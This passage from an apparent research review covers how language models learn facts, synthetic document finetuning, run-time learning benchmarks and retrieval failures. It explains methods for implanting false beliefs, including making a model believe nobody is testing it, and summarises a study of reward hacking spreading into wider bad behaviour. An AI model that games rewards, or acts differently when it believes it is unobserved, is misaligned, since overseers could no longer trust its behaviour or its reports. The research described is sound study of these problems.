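If the names share no active neurons, α · β is zero and the second term disappears. If they share some, as "Marlow depot" and "Marlow lamp" probably would, learning about one also shifts the model's representation of the other.

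An early remedy was to supply the missing direction by training models on every text twice, once normally and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." A model with about a billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

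Their explanation is that gradient descent, in a simplified one-layer transformer, prefers the simplest weights that fit the training data. They measure simplicity by the nuclear norm, which tends to be smaller when the rows of a matrix repeat each other. Here is a stripped-down version with one couple, where every link has a strength of 0 or 1:

| Training sentences | Norm without a link from Bob to Alice | Norm with that link |
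| --- | --- | --- |
| "Alice's husband is Bob" | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | 2.24 | 2 |

A model trained on only the husband sentence doesn't form the reverse link, because the link would make its weights more complicated. Training on the added sentences as well means the link makes the weights simpler. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

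A model that passes reversal tests, which ask for a fact in the opposite order from the training text, may still not have a single record of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied methods that improve performance on these tests by hiding part of a sentence and training the model to restore it. With this training, Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the training worked only if the model practised producing the name.

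Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states that the models used to answer forward and reversed questions about the same fact, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't use the step between two hidden states to distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they acknowledge that a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection. They didn't test Ma and colleagues' method. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, a shop that moves lamp returns to another depot and retrains its assistant in only one direction might leave the old answer in place for questions asked in the other.

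### Reasoning before the answer

A model might be able to reverse a trained fact if it reasons before answering. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, gave it a few examples of searching its memory in writing, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

The model drew conclusions that combine two trained facts about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts, which the model had learned without practice in reasoning about them. Adding written-out conclusions to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, did not help with the second set, because those conclusions covered only the first.

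Reversals with no alternative route remained difficult. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded, but did clearly worse than with the facts in its prompt. In one success, it identified the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken by recalling people one at a time and checking what each had done. It rejected Cassidy Hammond, who had designed a floating city, and Tessa Montgomery, who raced hoverboards, then went through more than a dozen other people.

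Each check goes from a name to its description, the direction the model had learned, so the model never reverses a fact. This guess-and-check method works only if the model produces the right name and remembers its description correctly, and the researchers found that such checks often went wrong. The experiment used only 120 names, and the researchers had trained the model to produce names from that list at random. The method would be much harder to use for a shop with 20,000 product codes.

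### Patterns that no training document states

Training can lead a model to conclusions it fails to draw from a prompt, even though the prompt has so far looked like the better place for a fact. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far an unnamed "City 50337" was from known cities. These cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error. The training data never identified the city and included no questions about its country or food. The fine-tuned model could still often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France and describe what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

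In other versions, models trained on single coin flips could then classify a coin as biased or fair. A model trained on inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as f(19) = 6, could infer that the function divides by three and rounds down. It could sometimes write the definition as code and calculate inverses. By contrast, the models in *Beyond Prediction* could rarely state the rule behind the examples in their prompt.

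Fine-tuning did better than putting examples in the prompt on every task, but the comparison favored fine-tuning. The prompt held at most 200 examples, whereas fine-tuning used up to 32,000, and the researchers had picked tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do. Results were also unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

These successes are compatible with the reversal curse, because every question about City 50337 contains the name that appeared throughout training. A reversed question, such as "Which numbered city is Paris?", requires the model to produce that name instead. I expect a model to have more trouble with this, although the published results described here don't settle it.

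A model can also apply an unstated pattern from its training more widely than anyone intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in that century. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can pick up which sources in their training data are reliable and learn more from those. A shop that trains its assistant on its archive may therefore teach it the unstated delivery rule, along with anything else the old decisions have in common.

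### Documents that take a fact for granted

Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to make a model treat a chosen statement as true. The statement is often false, because a model can't already know it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their method works like this:

1. **Describe the world.** They write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
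2. **Plan the documents.** A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each kind.
3. **Write and revise.** The model writes the documents, criticises them and improves them.
4. **Mix.** The researchers put a short marker before each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.
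5. **Train.** They fine-tune a chat model to predict the text, as in pretraining. The standard run used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages.

The variety of documents was important. Training on paraphrases of the original description produced a belief that carried over less well to related questions.

A similar process can change a model's beliefs about itself. *Social Priors* (2026) lists experiments on models' beliefs about their own training and about how AI systems behave, and applies the method to models' beliefs about their users.

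### How deeply a model holds a fact

"Belief" here means that a model acts as if something were true. Slocum and colleagues measure its depth by testing whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it in its hidden states the way it represents true statements.

For the cake claim, a related task is writing software for a smart oven, and a more distant one is estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. To challenge the model, the researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

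They compared document training with two other methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written for each fact. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one fact with another. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one detail of the story without making the rest consistent.

The prompted model used the false fact in related tasks about as readily as the model trained on documents. When challenged, the prompted model often gave up the fact, while the trained model usually defended it, sometimes with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. For example, a trained Qwen3 32B discussed both baking temperatures in its reasoning, including that 350°F was common advice, but still answered 450°F.

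This gives the two methods nearly opposite strengths. Suppose a customer insists that every shop counts refunds from the day of purchase. An assistant that has the delivery rule only in its prompt can use it to work out the deadline, but may accept the customer's claim instead. An assistant that learned the rule from documents is more likely to keep to it, but if those documents always stated the parts of the rule in the same order, it may fail on a question that reverses that order.

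Facts also differ in how easily a model accepts them:

| Kind of false fact | Example | After document training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually holds up; a strict probe can't tell it from a true fact |
| Earlier event that contradicts the training data | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually holds up; the strict probe misses three out of five |
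| Technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually holds up, but the strict probe detects it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapses under challenge; the strict probe detects it |

The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A single test can therefore give the wrong impression. A refund rule doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it is probably easier to implant.

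The results depend on the probe. Slocum and colleagues first trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements. It usually classified the false facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training documents, so its results couldn't explain why the prompted model abandoned them more easily. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any direction that separated true from false. This probe identified all the prompted false facts and most of the trained ones as false.

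Even so, the difference the probe found in hidden states may reflect wording rather than disbelief, since the generated documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### A belief that later training did not follow

A further test is whether an implanted belief affects what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny tried this with reward hacking, or earning a reward through a loophole, such as ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, as did the models that Betley, Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code. Other researchers had found that they could prevent the wider bad behavior by stating in the training prompt that exploiting the loophole was acceptable in that case.

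Jose and Stastny put the same idea into about 56,000 documents, which described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favorably and defended this view in debates. By the usual measures, the training had instilled the belief deeply. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on programming problems with loopholes.

The documents didn't protect the model. Its final scores on a combined measure of bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The documents had already raised one component of the score before the programming training, but the result remained when the researchers left that component out. The prompt did prevent the bad behaviour in models that hadn't seen the documents.

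In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model didn't already make. This time, learning to exploit loopholes did make the model more inclined to judge actions that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but, at this scale, doesn't easily replace an old one. They tested one model in one training environment, and a larger set of documents might have worked better. Still, the model passed tests of belief depth that had seemed demanding a year earlier, and its results on those tests didn't predict how it would respond to further training.

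### Treating any fact in a tag as known

Document training is slow because each new set of facts needs another training run. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to treat any fact placed in a special tag as something it already knew. They wanted it for safety tests that might require a model to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it.

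An ordinary model tends to treat a fact placed in its prompt as a claim that comes from the prompt. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without mentioning the prompt.

To change this, they generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents about them as before. They put a tag containing the fact before each document and trained the model to predict only the document. They also included true facts in tags, so that a tag wouldn't simply signal a falsehood, and ordinary questions, so that the model would behave normally without a tag.

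They then tested facts that had never appeared in training. A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in training facts, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

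The beliefs weakened when users objected. After two objections, the trained model still held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about that particular fact held to it more often. The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which followed about 90% of the tagged facts but at most 20% without mentioning the prompt. This may be because a more capable model is better at noticing where its information comes from.

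Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens has a matrix J that estimates how a small change in the hidden state there would change the final hidden state. An entry of 3, for example, means that raising one number slightly at this layer raises a certain number at the end by three times as much. The lens multiplies the hidden state by J and converts the result into words with the model's own output step:

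word scores at a layer = output step (J × hidden state)

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring words and counted those that express falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. Immediately after the model had read the tag, the average counts were:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That false fact | 0.006 |
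| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The trained model shows almost no sign of treating the tagged fact as false. However, its count also fell for untagged false statements in the prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3. Training may therefore have weakened the model's internal reaction to falsehoods in general, so the lack of a reaction to the tagged fact doesn't necessarily mean the model believes it.

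In a final stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward responses that followed the fact without mentioning its source. The model then matched individually trained ones on some tests. But the reward was essentially their own measure of belief, and they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. One result supports this concern. After this stage, the model held less firmly to facts with more falsity words in the lens, which was not the case before. For some facts, the lens had apparently picked up doubts that the responses no longer expressed.

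### Traces on unrelated text

Training a fact into a model can affect much more than its answers about that fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether certain things were real, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite". The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. After document training on a single false fact, the average was 34%. The model trained to accept tagged facts gave the invented things a 12% probability.

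*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of the training topic in a model's hidden states even when the model read unrelated text. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its hidden states over the first five tokens. They then translated this average into words. For a Gemma model trained on false baking facts, the top results included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they added the average to the model's hidden states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about a cake-baking method.

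They found such traces in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent that could see the traces was more than twice as good at working out the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Removing the trace made a model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. This suggests that the model had partly learned a constant bias towards the training topic, because every training example was about that topic.

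Adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. A shop training an assistant on its refund rule therefore has a reason to include everyday conversations, since an assistant trained only on refund cases may start to treat a question about light bulbs as a refund request.

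## Benchmarks in which a model must learn something new at run time

A shop that changes its refund rules every season won't want to retrain its AI assistant each time. It would be simpler if the assistant could read the new rules and apply them immediately, even if they are unlike anything in its training data. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well models can do this. Some supply the new material as text, and others require the model to discover it by acting.

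### Laws, rules and procedures written for the test

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, published CL-bench in February. Experts wrote 500 contexts, texts containing everything needed for the 1,899 accompanying tasks. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of work. The experts invented some of the material, altered some real material, and took the rest from sources too obscure or too recent for models to know well. The input averages 10,400 tokens per task, and the longest has 65,000.

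| Category | Example of a context | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain knowledge | The legal system of a fictional country | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 471 | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 199 | 18.1% |

Overall, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among the ten models in the launch test. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than its predecessor. All ten models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the frontier models of December 2026 can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

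When tested without the contexts, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was almost never enough. But a model may not need to build a new kind of structure to succeed. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge as new and the reasoning as something the model already has. For example, the law of a fictional country still has parties, precedents and exceptions, and a model that knows how these work in real legal systems can fill in the new details. Xie and colleagues similarly suggested that a model might perform an unseen task by recombining parts it learned separately.

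### A drone delivery with a step missing

One context is the documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. It lists the functions a program may call to log in, steer a drone, handle its cargo and meet safety rules. The model must turn an operator's request into a sequence of these calls and explain its choices. The system prompt requires it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented functions.

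An operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. He tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling "force_launch_override()", which doesn't exist. The model should therefore refuse to make that call and write out a permitted delivery, including the required airspace request.

Gemini 3 Pro rejected the function because it wasn't in the documentation. Its alternative left out the airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also didn't enter the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, which counts as a failure.

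By the tests used earlier for the refund rule, the model could repeat part of the documentation and apply it to an obvious violation, but it didn't combine the parts into a working procedure. Similarly, a shop's assistant could explain the refund rule correctly and then issue a return form with no order number or warehouse.

### What strict scoring does to the figure

Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria. As *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes them, they say what an answer must include, what it must not include, or what format it must have. A language model checks each one, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets them all. Suppose a task has 17 criteria, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one independently:

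| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 17 |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 84% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 92% | 24% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 80% | 2% |

On this calculation, GPT-5.1's score would be compatible with answers that were about 92% right, but the assumption that the criteria are independent is badly wrong. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a collection of published results, reports that GPT-5 mini met 54.5% of the criteria and solved 14% of the tasks in a setup called RLM. If the criteria were independent, it would have solved about one task in 30,000. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. This makes sense because a model that misreads the central rule of a context will miss many criteria at once. Strict scoring partly explains the low solve rates, but they can't be attributed to just a few slips in otherwise good answers.

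Grader errors also matter more under this system. If the grader wrongly rejected just 1% of the criteria that an answer met, it would fail about 16% of perfect answers to tasks with 17 criteria. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the grader. Two other models agreed with it more than 90% of the time, and so did people who checked 100 of its judgments. This agreement makes it less likely that GPT-5.1 favoured its own answers, but the solve rates could still be noticeably wrong.

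*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked whether the criteria demand things a reader couldn't have known. It traced 95.5% of the items that specify what an answer should be like to the task or its context. Another 4.1% were too short to judge, and only 70 items, or 0.4%, had no basis in the text. Even if each of those 70 belonged to a different task, they would affect fewer than 4% of the tasks.

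The benchmark has no human baseline. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote a context can't serve as fair test subjects, while other people may lack the background to follow it. Nobody knows whether a competent newcomer with a day to study the drone documentation would solve 30% or 90% of such tasks.

### Ignored and misapplied contexts

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several types. Depending on the model, 55 to 66% of failed answers ignored something in the context, 60 to 66% misapplied something, and 33 to 46% had the wrong format. Refusals made up at most 3.3%, and in these the model usually claimed that the context lacked information that was there.

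When the better models failed, they were less likely to have ignored the context. GPT-5.1 ignored it in 55.3% of its failed answers, and Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, in 66.3%. The share of failed answers in which a model misapplied the context hardly varied with overall performance. DeepSeek V3.2, which came last, had a slightly lower share than GPT-5.1.

These labels don't show whether a model that left out the airspace request missed the requirement or represented it but failed to act on it. Lepori and colleagues looked for this difference in open models.

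GPT-5.1 did slightly better at higher reasoning effort, solving 23.7% of the tasks at high effort and 21.2% at low effort. Solve rates fell as the input grew longer, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Length may not be the only cause, since longer contexts probably also have more interacting rules.

Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to work out laws from data than to apply stated rules, because scores in the discovery category were about six points lower on average. The subcategory scores only partly support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, well above its overall score. The category's average is low mainly because of observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Most models also solved fewer than 15%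 of the tasks on new mathematical systems, even though the context states the rules for those tasks.

### Turning a context into written skills

If models often overlook or misuse what they have read, it might help to have them study a context before anyone asks about it. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, present a method that does this without human help and without changing any weights. The product is a short file of rules and procedures, which they call skills. The method takes several rounds, and the same five roles appear in each:

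1. A challenger reads the context and writes practice tasks with criteria.
2. A reasoner attempts them, using the context and its current skills file.
3. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A proposer looks at the failed tasks together and works out what knowledge the skills file lacks.
5. A generator rewrites the file accordingly.

The challenger has its own skills file, which a second proposer and generator revise when the reasoner finds the tasks too easy. Over time this can go wrong. The challenger may produce ever stranger tasks, and the reasoner's file then fills up with advice for cases that hardly ever occur. Si and colleagues therefore don't automatically keep the last version. From each round they save the hardest failure and the easiest success, test every version of the file on all the saved tasks, and keep the version with the highest product of

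(hard tasks solved + 1) / (hard tasks + 1) and (easy tasks solved + 1) / (easy tasks + 1)

With five hard and five easy tasks, a version that solves two hard tasks and all five easy ones scores 3/6 × 6/6 = 0.50. A later version that solves four hard tasks but only two easy ones scores 5/6 × 3/6 = 0.42, so the earlier version ranks higher.

On CL-bench, the skills raised GPT-4.1's solve rate from 11.1% to 16.5%, GPT-5.1's from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. The full context stayed in the prompt, so the skills file gave the model no new information. The improvement fits the view that models often fail to use information in their prompts. It could also come from the extra computation, since the system had already worked through the context many times before it received the real question. GPT-5.1's starting score is close to the one Dou and colleagues measured at low reasoning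 effort, and in their tests high effort alone raised it to 23.7%. The skills may therefore add only about two percentage points to what longer reasoning achieves.

Simpler aids helped less. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising, reflecting on or checking the context brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt. In Wizwand's results, adding retrieval to GPT-5 mini's setup left the solve rate at 14%, while adding a component called PEEK raised it to 26%. All six solve rates in that list are even percentages, as they would be if the test had 50 tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks could well be chance.

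Written notes can also lose information. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), an unrelated test with a confusingly similar short name, gives a model a series of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. A system that remembers earlier tasks can discover this structure, and one that starts afresh each time can't. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, plain histories did better than notes:

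| Model | What it carries forward | Average reward | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Earlier tasks in the prompt | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A notepad | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | Earlier tasks in the prompt | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 | A notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a memory system | 0.148 | 0.224 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict Si and colleagues, whose reasoner had both the skills and the original text. A summary that replaces the original keeps only what its writer thought important at the time. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) makes the comparison more directly. An agent completes two basic tasks, then attempts a harder one with either the full record of what it did or only a written summary of the skills it learned. A shop that wants to try skills should probably add them to the prompt before the handbook and keep the handbook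 there too.

### Games without instructions

CL-bench mostly gives the model the rules in writing. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to play them to find out what its moves do and how to win. At release, people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. These results are a reason not to treat CL-bench's launch scores as a lasting limit.

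These results are strong evidence that a model can work out the structure of a new task within a session. A model can't have memorised the rules of a game it has never seen, and playing doesn't change its weights, so whatever it learns about the game has to be in its prompt, its notes or its hidden states. Such scores would be hard to explain on a strict version of the view that adaptation only selects among known tasks, unless those tasks include something as general as working out how a game works.

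The setup around the model clearly contributes to the score. This is the program that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves, and it can also determine how much of the earlier play the model still sees. With the same weights, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher in the adapted setup. Unless that setup contained hints about particular games, the model still had to discover the rules, but it presumably got more help keeping track of what it had discovered. A score therefore applies to a model together with its setup, and it may not carry over if a shop uses the model in a different one.

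Prior training may account for much of the rise since March. Developers can train a model on thousands of other games until it learns to explore efficiently, for instance by trying each move once and noting what changes. The model would then use this general method to learn each new game's rules at run time, much like the network that learned a general way to fit lines and could then fit new ones. This would be a real ability, but it might not extend beyond games of this kind to something like a shop's handbook.

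To separate these contributions, researchers need to compare the same model with and without its earlier experience. Another benchmark that Epoch AI describes, based on a board game, comes close to this comparison. A model plays eight games to learn and then two for a score, and the better of those two results is used. If it played as well in its first game as in its ninth, the score would reflect skill it already had. Epoch AI has also measured the gain relative to runs with part of the system removed, and the effect of giving the model a strategy guide.

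A winning score also doesn't show what the model has learned about the game. It might have learned the rules well enough to use them, or only a list of moves that happened to work. To find out which, a researcher could change one rule halfway through and see whether the model adjusts only the affected moves.

### Four ways for retrieval to fail

CL-bench puts all the necessary text in the prompt, but many real document collections are too large to fit and need retrieval. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers, and fetches the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Legal research tools and many customer service assistants work roughly this way.

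A wrong answer can come from several places, and they call for different repairs:

| Failure | In the shop | A test that isolates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search fetches the wrong text | It finds the clause on gift cards | Read the fetched passages before the answer |
| The text isn't enough to answer | It finds the refund clause but not the definition of "delivery" | Add the definition by hand and ask again |
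| The model prefers its memory | It has the clause and still counts from purchase | Change the clause and see whether the answer changes |
| The model quotes without reasoning | It cites "30 days from delivery" and gets the deadline wrong | Ask about an invented rule for which memory offers no answer |

Dou and colleagues complain that benchmarks which let models search for information rarely distinguish the first two failures from the last two. The distinction matters because improving one part of the system may do almost nothing if the trouble is in another. The overall accuracy is

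P(right) = P(text found) × P(right | found) + P(not found) × P(right | not found)

Suppose the search finds everything necessary for 40% of questions, a realistic figure judging by Wu and Xiao's contract tests. The model answers correctly 95% of the time with the full text and 35% of the time without it. Then

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.59

A model that never misused a complete text would raise this figure only to 0.61, so the shop could spend a lot on a stronger model and gain little. A better search program that found the text for 90% of questions would raise the figure to 0.89.

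In other collections the proportions are reversed. In the CL-bench results above, models failed most tasks even when given the complete text, and retrieval from that text did not raise GPT-5 mini's solve rate.

CL-bench barely tests the second failure, because its contexts always contain enough information to answer, so a model that never refused would not lose points. In a shop, an assistant that has only part of a clause should say that it can't tell, and one that never refused would make confident mistakes. A shop can test for this by leaving out the definition of "delivery" and checking whether the assistant asks for it.

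### When the document contradicts memory

Whether a model follows a text that contradicts its memory seems to depend on the model and on how much the text redefines. GPT-6 Astra almost always accepted Wu and Xiao's one-sentence redefinitions, while smaller models mostly failed to apply Mishra and colleagues' reassigned codebooks. Slocum and colleagues found that a model may also accept a false fact from the prompt but abandon it when challenged.

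Some CL-bench contexts contain such conflicts because the experts deliberately altered historical events, scientific definitions and technical specifications. Dou and colleagues warn that what a model learned in pretraining can mislead it in these cases. But they group the scores by kind of task, which mixes altered material with new material. Comparing the two would be valuable, because if models did much worse on altered physics than on equally difficult invented physics, their memory of real physics would be a likely cause.

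A shop can run a small version of this comparison if it chooses the altered rule carefully. If it changes the refund period to 20 days from delivery, the lamp's deadline becomes 31 March, the same date an assistant would get by counting 30 days from purchase, so a correct answer wouldn't show which rule the assistant had used. With 45 days from delivery, the deadline is 25 April. A customer who asks on 20 April should then get the refund under the altered clause, but not under the usual rule or the shop's old one.

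Following the document isn't always correct either. If the search program fetches last year's handbook, a model that follows whatever it receives will apply an expired rule. The assistant has to use the handbook over its memory and the current clause over the old one, so it needs some way to tell which text applies. *StateBench* (2026), released in November by the research institute Ai2, tests how well models track facts that change over a long document. Ai2 points out that some of these problems require only finding the latest update, which would be enough for a handbook with a single amended clause.

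### Locating a rule and reasoning from it

Legal tasks in CL-bench suggest that reasoning from a text is much harder for models than finding the relevant part. In one group of tasks, the model has to locate and apply a provision in regulations organised like a reference manual. All ten models solved more than 29% of these, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the other group, the model has to give legal advice on a complicated situation by identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and reasoning from legal principles to a conclusion. Scores on these tasks were much lower, by more than 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max.

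The two groups use different contexts and criteria, so the gap between them doesn't measure reasoning alone. A controlled test would keep the text the same and vary only the number of reasoning steps needed to get from it to the answer. For the shop, the first question could ask how long customers have to return a lamp. The next could give the delivery date and ask for the deadline, and the last could add a second parcel and a deadline that falls on a Sunday. If the assistant quotes the right clauses every time but its deadlines become less accurate with each added step, a better search program won't help.

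## What is known from products in use

Once the shop's assistant is answering customers, the owner can read its replies. Real customers write messier questions than those in a test: they confuse the order date with the delivery date, ask about two parcels in one message, or insist that a friend got a refund. The assistant also works from the shop's actual documents, including the old handbook that nobody deleted. The owner can see how the search program, prompt and model work together, and how staff act on the answers.

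The owner usually can't see why the assistant gave a particular answer. If it refuses the lamp refund, the search program may have missed the clause, the model may have misread it, the model may have followed a pattern from training and counted from the purchase date, or the customer may have typed the wrong date. Saved copies of the fetched passages would help narrow down the cause, but outsiders seldom get all of them. Ordinary use also lacks a comparison, such as the same customers asking an assistant that has no handbook.

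### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell AI assistants that search their databases and answer lawyers' questions from what they find. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They had registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't select the ones the products got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, some concerned law that had changed or differed between courts, and some contained a false premise.

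Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, with proper sources | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Refused, or gave no sources | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search program. But the answers that the two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw and Practical Law) did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

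The products list the documents they found, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and sort the hallucinations by likely cause. They give each cause as a share of a product's hallucinations. Multiplying by the hallucination rates gives shares of all questions, which are easier to compare:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
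| The search missed the most relevant sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from the text | 5% | 20% | 8% |

A hallucination can have more than one cause. Poor searches led to hallucinations about equally often in all three products, and Westlaw's higher rate came mostly from how the model used the retrieved text. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

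Two cases show the difference between failing to find the right source and misreading it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Westlaw had the right passage about the online game Second Life but misread it. Its answer was that a court had recognised players' full rights in their creations, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

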